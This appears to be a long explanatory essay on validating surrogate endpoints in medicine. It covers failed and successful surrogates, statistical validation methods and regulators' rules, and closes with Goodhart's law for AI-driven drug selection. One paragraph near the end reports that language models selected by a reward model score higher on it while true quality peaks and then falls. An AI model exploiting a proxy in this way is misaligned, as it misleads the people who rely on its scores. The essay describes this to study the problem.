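Doctors would have had trouble noticing the problem in ordinary practice. In CAST's pilot study, 19% of the placebo group had a serious event within a year that could have looked like a drug's side effect, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). Extra beats also became less frequent without an active drug. A doctor without a placebo group for comparison could therefore have credited the drug with reducing the extra beats and blamed the deaths on the disease.

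### Hormone therapy

Women who took oestrogen after menopause had less coronary heart disease than women who didn't, and oestrogen improves cholesterol levels. The two facts seemed to support each other, but the women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with.

*Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention* (Hulley, Grady and colleagues, 1998) compared the hormones with placebo in 2,763 women with coronary disease. The hormones lowered LDL by 11% and raised HDL by 10% relative to placebo. Over about four years, 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 176 on placebo. A fall in LDL of that size should prevent roughly one event in ten, and the trial was too small to rule out that benefit.

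The Women's Health Initiative was much larger, with 16,608 women, most of whom had no heart disease. *Estrogen plus progestin and the risk of coronary heart disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reported a hazard ratio for coronary disease of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54), and 1.81 in the first year. These results are hard to reconcile with a 10% benefit. Blood clots are the most likely pathway that the surrogate missed, since 34 women on hormones in the earlier trial had a clot in a vein or lung, compared with 12 on placebo.

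The result doesn't apply equally to every hormone treatment. *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease* reports a separate trial of oestrogen alone, in which the hazard ratio was 0.95 overall and 0.63 for women in their fifties. The second figure's confidence interval is 0.36 to 1.08, so it might reflect a real benefit of starting earlier or just luck.

### Intensive glucose lowering

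Doctors track diabetes with HbA1c, a blood measurement that reflects average sugar levels over the past two to three months. Each extra percentage point of HbA1c is associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12% to 14% more deaths. Guidelines had already begun to recommend near-normal levels for some patients when the ACCORD trial tested whether aiming for those levels was safe and effective.

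In *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) report results for 10,251 people with diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Intensive treatment lowered median HbA1c to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% under standard treatment. If the observed associations of HbA1c with cardiovascular events and death had been causal, the 1.1-point difference should have cut events by about 17% and deaths by about 12%. Events fell by 10%, which was not statistically significant. But 257 people in the intensive group died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the investigators stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

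Non-fatal heart attacks fell by 24% while deaths from cardiovascular causes rose by 35%, so the treatment may have helped through one mechanism and harmed through another. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs of every class, gained more weight and had about three times as many episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help. Gerstein and colleagues looked for the cause of the extra deaths among these differences and didn't find it.

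The evidence of harm is weaker in ACCORD than in CAST. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* shows that another large trial, ADVANCE, reached a similar HbA1c with slightly fewer deaths. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, a longer follow-up of ACCORD, found no lasting effect on deaths from any cause, though cardiovascular deaths were still 20% higher. ACCORD does fairly firmly rule out the 12% reduction in deaths predicted from the surrogate.

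Later diabetes drugs give more reason to doubt HbA1c as a surrogate for death. After evidence that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart attacks, the FDA began to require trials that rule out cardiovascular harm (Schievink, Lambers Heerspink and colleagues, 2014, *The Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Regulating Medicines for Cardio-Renal Disease*). In one of these trials, EMPA-REG OUTCOME (2015), the drug empagliflozin lowered HbA1c by only about half a percentage point, and less as time went on, but deaths fell by 32%. Empagliflozin probably reduces deaths mostly through effects that HbA1c doesn't measure.

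### Other cases, and a failure in the opposite direction

Fleming and DeMets give many more examples, including these:

| Treatment | Effect on the surrogate | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Quinidine for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 50% in normal rhythm after a year, against 25% | 2.9% died, against 0.8% |
| Milrinone for heart failure | Heart pumped more blood | 29% died, against 23% |
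| Flosequinan for heart failure | Patients could exercise more | Risk 43% higher |
| Leucovorin added to chemotherapy for bowel cancer | Tumours shrank in 23%, against 11% | Almost no difference |

A surrogate endpoint can also miss a benefit if the drug works through a mechanism the endpoint doesn't measure. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because their immune cells can't kill the bacteria they swallow. Researchers expected interferon gamma to restore this killing. They first planned a short trial that would measure only bacterial killing, then extended it to count infections. The drug cut the rate of serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so after the shorter trial they would have discarded an effective drug.

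Fleming and DeMets looked for failures, so their examples can't show how often surrogates fail. They also doubted some treatments that turned out well, such as calcium channel blockers, a class of blood pressure drug they suspected might do hidden harm. In the ALLHAT trial of about 33,000 people (2002), the calcium channel blocker amlodipine prevented heart attacks as well as an older diuretic did, though patients taking it had more heart failure.

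### Surrogates that worked

HIV researchers replaced the CD4 count with a better surrogate, viral load. Viral load is the amount of virus in the blood, so it measures the cause of the disease directly. In *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025) call a fall in viral load a reliable predictor of slower disease progression.

In 1996 Fleming and DeMets were still cautious, because the new protease inhibitors reduced the virus substantially but only for a short time. Combining drugs made the effect last. In 1997 the ACTG 320 trial tested adding the protease inhibitor indinavir to two older drugs in about 1,150 patients. Adding indinavir reduced the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%, and the changes in viral load matched the clinical results.

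The START trial (2015) repeated Concorde's comparison of immediate and deferred treatment, this time with drug combinations that could suppress the virus for years. Among 4,685 people, immediate treatment cut serious illness and death by 57%. Early treatment can therefore help patients, but the small gain in CD4 cells in Concorde was poor evidence that zidovudine alone would do so.

Diuretics, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers lower blood pressure in different ways, and all of them prevent cardiovascular disease, which supports using blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. If the benefit came from some other effect of one drug class, the other classes should not show it. The Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2021) pooled data on about 345,000 people from 48 trials and found that lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut major cardiovascular events by about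 10%.

A surrogate can still fail for a new drug. Schievink and colleagues cite aliskiren, which lowered blood pressure in the ALTITUDE trial, but patients taking it had more strokes. They also asked 74 people from regulators, companies and universities to rate surrogates from 1 to 5. Blood pressure scored 3.6 as a surrogate for cardiovascular outcomes, and HbA1c scored 2.6.

LDL cholesterol looked less promising as a surrogate endpoint at first. Before statins were widely used, a meta-analysis pooled the results of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol. On average, the treatments cut cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary disease by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. The treatments included hormones and other drugs with serious side effects.

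A Scandinavian trial of 4,444 patients then found that the statin simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and deaths from any cause by 30%. Ezetimibe, which reduces cholesterol absorption from the gut, and the PCSK9 inhibitors also prevented cardiovascular events in large trials. Together, these trials and the genetic evidence now make it very hard to argue that LDL is merely a marker.

Even so, the 50 early trials show that a surrogate can predict one outcome but not another. They correctly predicted fewer coronary deaths, but using them to predict total deaths would have given a badly wrong answer. The claim about compound X concerns deaths from any cause, so a biomarker that predicts only heart disease would be too narrow.

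Unlike most of the failed surrogates, the successful ones were close to the cause of the harm, and trials had shown that changing them improved the outcome. This evidence is stronger when the trials used several unrelated methods to change the surrogate. A new biomarker of ageing can't have such evidence until researchers have done outcome trials. The formal methods for validating a surrogate need the same kind of evidence. Even a very good surrogate can't rule out harm from an untested drug, since torcetrapib and hormone therapy both lowered LDL but still caused harm.

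### How well supported are the surrogates regulators accept?

Drug approvals routinely rely on surrogates. Ayupova and colleagues cite an FDA figure that 45% of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 relied on validated surrogates. The agency can also grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" and then require a confirmatory trial, as it did for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

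In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a review in JAMA, Wallach and colleagues examined 37 surrogates from the FDA's public list, all for chronic diseases other than cancer. They searched for meta-analyses that compared effects on the surrogate with effects on clinical outcomes, and found none for 22 of the 37 (59%). They concluded that most of the 37 lacked strong support of this kind.

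The 22 surrogates may still be valid. Some of the diseases are rare and may never have enough trials for a meta-analysis, and the FDA can see unpublished company data. But for a common disease with many causes, regulatory acceptance alone is weak evidence that a surrogate predicts the outcomes patients care about.

### Warning signs

Someone assessing a claim that rests on a surrogate should look for these problems:

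- The evidence comes from comparing people who differ in other ways. Women who chose hormone therapy had less heart disease, but women who got it by chance did not.
- People who inherit a better level of the surrogate don't have better outcomes, as with HDL.
- The treatment also changes another measurement for the worse. Torcetrapib had raised blood pressure before its large trial began.
- The surrogate measures quantity when quality matters too. Fluoride produced denser bones that broke more often.
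- The surrogate also improves in trials of treatments that don't work, as the CD4 count did.
- Reaching the target takes much heavier treatment. In ACCORD, patients took more drugs and had more episodes of low blood sugar.
- Nobody has counted deaths against a placebo group. The drugs tested in CAST were already in wide use when somebody finally did.

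## How a surrogate endpoint is validated

To use the blood protein that compound X lowers as a surrogate for death, researchers have to show that when a treatment lowers the protein, deaths fall by a predictable amount. Since 1989, statisticians have proposed several ways of showing this, mostly to fix problems with earlier ones.

### Evidence from a single trial

The statistician Ross Prentice published the first formal criteria in 1989, according to Stijven and Gilbert (2026), in *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices*. Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a sound way to test whether it affects the outcome. In practice, researchers look for four things in a trial that measured both:

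1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value have the same outcomes.

The last condition is meant to catch drugs like torcetrapib. If a drug does harm that the surrogate doesn't reflect, treated people will do worse than untreated people with the same reading. But no trial can prove that a difference is exactly zero, and a surrogate is more likely to pass in a small trial than in a large one because a small trial is less likely to detect any remaining difference.

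In 1992 Freedman and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no test with a proportion. Researchers estimate the drug's effect on the outcome twice, first comparing everyone in the two treatment groups and then comparing only people with the same surrogate value. If the log hazard ratio is −0.16 the first time and −0.04 the second, the surrogate explains 1 − 0.04/0.16, or 75%, of the effect.

*Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) calls this proportion highly unstable. Calculating it requires dividing by the estimated treatment effect, which is uncertain. In a trial with 80% power, the expected effect is only 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the two estimates in such a trial have a correlation of 0.95, the 95% interval around that 75% runs from about 20% to 130%.

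*Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis* (Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau, 2025) describes a more basic problem. Randomisation makes the whole treated group comparable to the whole placebo group, but it doesn't make treated and untreated people with the same protein level comparable. If X lowers everyone's level by 10, treated people with a level of 50 would have had a level of 60 without it. If frail people tend to have high levels, these treated people are probably frailer than untreated people with a level of 50, and X will look less effective than it is. A newer approach, causal mediation analysis, defines the proportion more carefully, but it needs strong assumptions and usually still relies on one trial.

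One trial gives only one pair of numbers, the drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Fitting a line that relates the two effects requires more than one trial.

### Individuals and trials

In 2000 Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues introduced the meta-analytic approach, which pools many trials to measure two associations. The individual-level association is how closely the surrogate and the outcome are correlated among participants, after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level association is how well treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the outcome across trials.

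A surrogate can have a strong individual-level association and no trial-level association. In the invented data below, four trials each compare a different drug with placebo, with 1,000 people in each group. In every placebo group, 40% of people have a good protein reading after a year. Over the next ten years, 10% of those with a good reading and 20% of those with a poor one die, for a total of 160 deaths per placebo group.

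| Drug | Share with a good reading (placebo 40%) | Deaths among good and poor readings (placebo 10% and 20%) | Deaths per 1,000 (placebo 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 9% and 17% | 130 |
| B | 60% | 12% and 27% | 180 |
| C | 70% | 9% and 19% | 120 |
| D | 80% | 13% and 23% | 150 |

In every group, people with a good reading die about half as often as people with a poor one, so a doctor could use the protein to identify patients at risk. If the drugs affected deaths only through the protein, the last column would be 150, 140, 130 and 120. But the correlation between the rise in good readings and the change in deaths is exactly zero.

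The usual measure of trial-level association is the trial-level R². Researchers treat each trial as a point, with the effect on the surrogate along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other, and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. It is 0 in the invented data and would be 1 if every trial fell exactly on a sloping line.

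Fitting the line to published results in the ordinary way can mislead, because both effects are estimates and both come from the same patients. If chance puts healthier people in the treated group, the drug will seem to improve both the surrogate and the outcome, which can create an association even if the surrogate is useless. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues) recommends models that allow for both problems. It ranks trial-level association as the strongest evidence for a surrogate, followed by individual-level association and then biological plausibility.

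*End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues, 2024) reports a milder gap in real data on a slow-growing blood cancer. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer gets worse or the patient dies. Its correlation with overall survival was above 0.9. The paper calls this a patient-level correlation, although it was calculated by comparing survival rates across 12 trials. The correlation between treatment effects on the two outcomes was only 0.75 (R² = 0.56). One likely reason is that patients can take other effective drugs when the leukaemia returns, so a first treatment that delays relapse doesn't always lengthen life.

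Even the correlation of 0.75 is much less certain than it looks. Simon and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.76, which is what the standard formula produces if each of the 8,065 patients counts as a data point. But a trial-level correlation has one data point per comparison, and with 21 comparisons the same formula gives about 0.47 to 0.89.

### The surrogate threshold effect

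The fitted line can also give the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect a new drug can have on the surrogate that still predicts a real benefit with stated confidence, usually 95%. Burzykowski and Buyse introduced this measure in 2006.

Suppose that in past trials the log hazard ratio for death fell by 0.20 for each standard deviation of improvement in the surrogate, and that the error in predicting a new trial's effect has a standard deviation of 0.05. For a drug that improves the surrogate by s standard deviations:

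predicted log hazard ratio = −0.20 × s, give or take 1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098

The whole range is below zero only if 0.20 × s is more than 0.098, so the threshold is 0.098/0.20, or about 0.49 standard deviations. A drug that improves the surrogate by 0.3 standard deviations is below the threshold. Its predicted hazard ratio is 0.94, with a range from 0.85 to 1.04. The drug is more likely to help than to harm, but we can't rule out harm from the surrogate alone.

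The threshold depends on what counts as a benefit. The claim about compound X is true if deaths fall by at least 10%, which is a log hazard ratio of −0.105. To predict that with the same confidence, X would have to improve the surrogate by (0.105 + 0.098)/0.20, or about 1.02 standard deviations.

These figures treat the slope as exact, but a slope estimated from only a few trials is always uncertain. If the true slope were −0.15, the threshold would rise from 0.49 to 0.65 standard deviations. The new drug's effect on the surrogate is uncertain too, so the lower end of its confidence interval should be above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.49, the measured improvement would have to be at least 0.58 in a trial of 2,000 people, where the margin of error is about 0.09, and at least 0.77 in a trial of 200.

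R² can be a poor guide to how well a surrogate predicts, because it depends on how much the past drugs differed in their effects on the surrogate. With the slope and error above, R² is 0.72 if the standard deviation of those effects across trials is 0.4, but only 0.39 if it is 0.2. The prediction for a new drug is equally accurate in both cases. This supports the technical guidance from NICE, the British body that assesses treatments. According to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, the guidance suggests that cut-offs for correlation may be unnecessary and that the focus should be on predictions and their uncertainty.

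### What assessors and regulators require

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses how much new treatments benefit patients, is the only such agency that uses a numerical cut-off. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) grades a correlation between treatment effects as high if the lower end of the confidence interval is at least 0.85. A high correlation supports the surrogate, provided that the validation study is reliable. A correlation of 0.7 or less is low and counts as proof that the surrogate is not valid. The leukaemia result of 0.75 is in the unclear grade between these cut-offs, and its confidence interval is wide enough to cover all three grades.

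When the correlation is unclear, IQWiG compares the drug's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate threshold effect. If the validation study is highly reliable and the drug's whole 95% confidence interval lies beyond the threshold, that can count as proof of benefit. If only the 80% interval lies beyond it, that can count as an "indication", a weaker grade.

Good surrogates often fail these tests because there are too few trials. *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment* (Buch and Schönstein, 2025) simulated a surrogate with a true correlation of 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 people and hazard ratios of 0.7, the surrogate had only about a 40% chance of reaching the level of proof through the threshold method, and a lower chance through the correlation method. Buch and Schönstein work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, which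 would benefit from looser rules, but the underlying problem is that a line fitted to only five points is imprecise.

The German record is strict too. *Review of Surrogate Endpoints’ Acceptance Trends in German HTA* covers 151 assessments between 2011 and June 2025 that referred to surrogates, and counts only six distinct surrogates that the authorities accepted. (This isn't an acceptance rate, since one surrogate can appear in many assessments.)

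The FDA has three categories, which it describes in FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*:

| Category | Evidence that it predicts benefit | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Still under evaluation | Further research |
| Reasonably likely | Strong mechanism or epidemiology, but too little clinical data | Accelerated approval, followed by a confirmatory trial |
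| Validated | Clear mechanism and strong clinical data | Traditional approval |

RAPS (2018), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA decides case by case whether a new drug can use a surrogate on the agency's public list. The FDA has no official statistical threshold for any category of surrogate, so researchers set their own.

Ge and colleagues describe criteria that a research team used for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. The surrogate was whether a sensitive test could still find cancer cells after treatment. To count the surrogate as validated, the team required at least one of two R² estimates to be above 0.8 and neither to be below 0.7, and it also set conditions on the confidence intervals and the individual-level association. A surrogate that missed the R² thresholds could still count as reasonably likely if its individual-level odds ratio was significant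 and above 3. In April 2024, an FDA advisory committee backed using the surrogate for accelerated approval.

Ge and colleagues then tested the method on simulated trials with known true values. When the true R² was 0.95, the average estimate was about 0.70, and when it was 0.30, the average estimate was about 0.39. An excellent surrogate could therefore look mediocre. The odds ratio estimates were much less accurate, averaging 5.6 when the true value was 1, which means no association. If this bias also affects real data, a useless surrogate could easily exceed the threshold of 3.

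Surrogate endpoints are especially hard to validate for slow diseases. Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that affects 6 to 7 million people, damages the heart or gut in about 30% of those with a chronic infection, often decades later. Doctors can check whether antibodies disappear after treatment, but in one group of treated women this took a median of 26 years. Newer tests detect changes sooner, but Loy, Pinazo and colleagues conclude in *A Perspective on Biomarkers, Candidates for Surrogate End Points* (2026) that none has enough evidence to count as validated in adults, partly because it takes so long to find out whether patients stay well.

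### Estimating the chance of a surrogate paradox

Drug B in the invented data is an example of the surrogate paradox. It raised the share of people with good readings from 40% to 60%, and people with good readings lived longer, but deaths rose from 160 to 180.

Wang and Taylor showed in 2002 that a drug that improves readings can't increase deaths if better readings go with fewer deaths and if treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same reading. Drug A meets both conditions. Drug B fails the second, because 12% of people with good readings died on the drug, compared with 10% on placebo, and 27% of people with poor readings died on the drug, compared with 20% on placebo. Drug D also fails the second condition, but it prevented deaths. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that failing a condition doesn't show that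 a drug is harmful. Researchers can check the conditions only in a trial that has already counted the deaths.

Newer methods estimate the probability that a drug is harmful when its trial has measured only the surrogate. The simplest version follows from the threshold calculation. The drug that improved the surrogate by 0.3 had a predicted log hazard ratio of −0.06. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, there is an 11.5% chance that the true value is above zero, which would mean the drug is harmful. Elliott and colleagues proposed a fuller version in 2015, which also assumes that effects follow a bell curve.

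Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, make fewer assumptions about how the surrogate relates to the outcome. Their method has four steps:

1. Use completed trials to estimate the average outcome at each surrogate value, separately for treated and untreated people.
2. Measure how much these curves differ from trial to trial.
3. Generate several hundred plausible pairs of curves for the new trial, and use each pair to predict outcomes from the surrogate values measured there.
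4. Count how often the treated group comes out worse.

They call the result the "resilience probability", although it is the probability of the paradox, so a low number is good.

A cruder version works on the invented data. Suppose a fifth drug raises the share of good readings to 60%. If people taking it died at the same rates as placebo patients with the same readings, there would be 140 deaths. To exceed the placebo group's 160 deaths, the drug would have to raise death rates at a given reading by more than 14%. Deaths on drugs A to D were 13% lower, 29% higher, 8% lower and 25% higher than predicted from the readings in the same way. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of those four ratios of actual to predicted deaths gives a 36% chance that the fifth drug increases deaths.

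The 2025 method needs only one earlier study, but the researcher can't estimate from one study how much the curves vary, and so has to choose a figure for the variation. In the crude version, with an expected error of zero, a standard deviation of 5% gives the fifth drug a 0.4% chance of increasing deaths, and a standard deviation of 20% gives it a 25% chance. The 2026 method estimates the variation from several trials. It still assumes that the new trial differs from the old ones only as much as they differ from each other, but a trial of a drug with a new kind of side effect may differ more.

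### Combining several early measures

Researchers are less likely to miss harm from a drug if they track several measures. The surrogate index combines these measures into one number, the outcome they jointly predict.

For compound X, researchers might start with old health records that include people's blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and grip strength, and record who died over the next ten years. They would fit a model that predicts death from these measures, age and sex. After a year of the new trial, they would enter each participant's measurements into the model. If it predicted that 13.9% of the placebo group and 12.9% of the X group would die within ten years, the estimated benefit would be one percentage point.

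This estimate is right only under strong assumptions: the treatment must affect deaths entirely through the measures in the index (Prentice's fourth condition), and the link between those measures and death must be the same in the trial as in the old records. An index that included blood pressure might have picked up some of torcetrapib's harm, but an index of cholesterol, kidney function and grip strength would not reveal that a drug caused fatal heart rhythms.

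Stijven and Gilbert treat the index as one more candidate surrogate and measure its trial-level association across completed trials, so they don't have to assume that it captures the whole effect. They prove that, under certain conditions, no other way of reducing the measures to a single number gives a stronger trial-level association. They apply the method to antibody measurements in COVID vaccine trials. Their analysis assumes that the available trials are a random sample from a population of possible trials, and they warn that its conclusions might not hold for vaccines with a different mechanism.

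### Drugs that belong to no tested class

Under its *General Methods* (2025), IQWiG normally considers a surrogate only if researchers have validated it in similar patients and for comparable treatments, such as drugs that work in a similar way. European guidance similarly asks for several randomised trials, limited to the kind of treatment under study and the relevant stage of the disease, according to *Surrogate outcome validation within the new EU HTA guidance framework* (2025).

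In leukaemia, a surrogate validated on patients given one type of treatment would have been misleading for patients given another. Simon and colleagues measured how closely disease progression and death went together in individual patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They found 0.52 for chemotherapy-based treatment and 0.91 for newer targeted drugs. The difference may not come from the drugs' biology, because the patients on targeted drugs had a shorter follow-up and far fewer of them had gone on to a second treatment.

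An AI-designed drug can avoid this problem if earlier drugs act on the same target. For a new molecule that blocks PCSK9, researchers can use the existing trials of PCSK9 inhibitors and the long record of LDL as a surrogate. But if X blocks a protein that no earlier drug has targeted, its class has no outcome trials, and producing that evidence would take the same slow trials that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Ten trials like the 18,000-person one described earlier would need 180,000 people. By the time they finished, researchers would no longer need a surrogate to judge X, so it would mainly help with later drugs in the same class.

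Researchers can get around this by using evidence from other classes. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe Bayesian models that use data from all classes but let the link between surrogate and outcome vary from class to class. Allowing for this variation makes the prediction for a new class less precise. In the threshold example, suppose differences between classes add an error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the existing 0.05. The combined error is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.112, and the threshold rises from 0.49 to 1.10 standard deviations. Even this calculation assumes researchers know how much classes differ, and three or four tested classes would give only a rough estimate.

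The case for applying a surrogate to a new kind of drug is strongest when the surrogate itself causes the outcome, as LDL and blood pressure do, because a new drug that lowers either will probably help. But this covers only the benefit that comes through the surrogate, not the drug's side effects.

Early trials can provide some direct evidence about side effects. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, advise researchers to consider recording the real outcome even in trials too small to give a clear answer, because the data can reveal harm and help validate the surrogate later. If the planned 2,000-person trial of compound X followed people for three years, it would record about 90 deaths, which is enough to detect an increase as large as the one in CAST but far too few to distinguish a 15% cut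 in mortality from a 15% rise.

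## What changes when an AI selects candidates by a surrogate

People chose most of the drugs in a surrogate's record for reasons other than their effect on the surrogate. Chemists developed statins to block an enzyme that makes cholesterol, and trials later showed that the fall in LDL went with fewer heart attacks. An AI system that searches thousands of compounds for the largest fall in LDL, without starting from a mechanism, could rank a compound that damages the liver next to the statins, because the liver makes most of the particles that become LDL. The trial-level association measured in statin trials wouldn't apply to that compound.

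This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. The law covers two effects. One is regression to the mean. A top score is partly luck, so the top-scoring candidate is usually worse than it looks, though still better than average. The other is that a wide search finds candidates that change the measure without changing the outcome.

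### The best of 500

Suppose an AI system picks compound X out of 500 because X lowers the blood protein most. Each compound has an effect on the protein and an effect on mortality, both measured in standard deviations, with the average compound at zero. If both effects follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.3, the calculation has four steps:

1. The highest of 500 random draws from a bell curve is on average 3.04 standard deviations above the mean.
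2. The expected benefit for mortality is the correlation times that score, 0.3 × 3.04 = 0.91.
3. The true benefit varies around 0.91 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.954.
4. X is harmful if its true benefit is below zero. That is 0.91/0.954 = 0.95 standard deviations below the expected value, which happens about 17% of the time.

If one standard deviation is a 5% change in the death rate, the expected cut in deaths from X is about 4.6%. The claimed cut of 15% would be expected only if the protein predicted deaths perfectly. The chance that X cuts deaths by at least 10%, the threshold for counting the claim as true, is about 13%, compared with 2.3% for a compound picked at random. Ranking first out of 500 is therefore evidence for the claim, but the claim is still probably false.

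The result also depends on the average compound doing no harm. If the average compound raises mortality by half a standard deviation, X's expected benefit falls to 0.41 and the chance that it is harmful rises to 33%.

Searching more compounds raises the expected benefit slowly, to 1.46 for the best of a million. A better surrogate helps much more. With a correlation of 0.4, the best of about 54 compounds is as good as the best of 500 at 0.3, while matching that at 0.2 would take more than 200,000 compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a similar model of drug discovery and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a 10-fold or even 100-fold change in screening power. They suggest this helps explain why the cost of developing a drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though screening became far cheaper.

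The exact order of the top candidates means little. Within the top 1% of compounds, the correlation between the two effects is only about 0.1, because these compounds have such similar scores on the protein. The fifth compound on the list may well be a better choice than the first if it has a better safety record.

### When the link weakens at the extremes

The calculation so far assumes that each extra standard deviation on the surrogate adds 0.3 to the expected benefit, however high the score. Nobody can check whether this holds at very high scores on a new surrogate, because few past drugs have scored that high. The table uses the same rule up to a score of 2 and a different one above it.

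| Effect of each further standard deviation above 2 | Best of 500: expected benefit | Best of 500: chance of harm | Best of a million: expected benefit | Best of a million: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 | 0.91 | 17% | 1.46 | 6% |
| Adds nothing | 0.60 | 26% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Subtracts 0.5 | 0.08 | 47% | −0.83 | 81% |

In the bottom row, the best of 500 compounds has about a 2% chance of cutting deaths by 10%, no better than a compound picked at random, and searching more compounds makes the result worse.

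Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect of optimising a measure depends a lot on how often it is very far from the true goal. If the goal and the gap between the two both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the gap, pushing the measure higher keeps improving the goal. If the gap instead has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from large gaps. In one of their examples, the largest gaps also tend to go with the smallest benefits. With one choice of parameters, doubling the required score cuts the average benefit to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes how further optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as the tail gets heavier.

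AI developers have seen this happen when they have a language model write many answers and keep the one that a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, scores highest. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's reward model score keeps rising, but its score on a more reliable measure peaks and then falls. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that selection among normally distributed scores can explain why true quality rises more slowly than the measured score, but not why it falls. The fall must therefore have a cause other than ordinary regression to the mean.

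Similar failures occur in drug design. In *PairIT* (2026), an AI system modified molecules to improve properties predicted by other models. Without a penalty for changing the original molecule too much, it converged on molecules that those models scored too highly. The penalty largely fixed this while keeping predicted activity high.

Chemists also use docking programs, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein, to decide what to test in the lab. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes work by Brian Shoichet's group, which had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. Some molecules got excellent scores only because of flaws in the program, and did nothing when tested. If one molecule in a million scored well because of such flaws, the library would contain about 1,700 of them, more than the roughly 1,400 molecules the group made and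 tested.

Larger searches can still find better drug candidates. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) found that searching 1.7 billion molecules instead of 99 million doubled the hit rate and produced more potent hits. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent compounds from 2.6 billion molecules than from 7 million, although the smaller search led to only 34 laboratory tests. But chemists can discard a false hit after a laboratory test, whereas if the outcome takes ten years, a false hit can stay at the top of the list for most of that time.

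### ClockBase Agent

*Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles* (Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for ageing interventions. The system, ClockBase Agent, re-analyses public data from old experiments, most of which did not study ageing. It uses about 2 million human and mouse samples and more than 40 ageing clocks, which are statistical models that estimate biological age or mortality risk from molecular data.

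The system uses AI agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. One agent identifies the treated and control samples in each experiment and runs a statistical test. Another interprets the result using published research, and a third scores the intervention. The agents made 43,602 comparisons from 13,211 mouse datasets of gene activity. The platform has more than 40 clocks, but Ying and colleagues assessed these interventions mainly with one that predicts mortality in mice.

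More than 500 interventions significantly lowered biological age, including fenofibrate, a drug for abnormal blood fats, and ouabain, which acts on the heart. Ying and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, which should keep false alarms to about 5% of the significant results. But this correction only deals with chance, so an intervention that really lowers the clock reading without slowing ageing would still pass.

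Some of the top 20 look doubtful. Deletion of the gene NF1 ranks third, yet people who inherit a faulty copy get a disease that causes tumours and shortens life. The deletion may do less harm if it affects only certain cells. Another entry compares two strains of mice rather than testing a treatment. The scoring agent was supposed to catch meaningless comparisons. It scored 15,013 and penalised 12.3% of them as biologically implausible, but it gave this one a high score.

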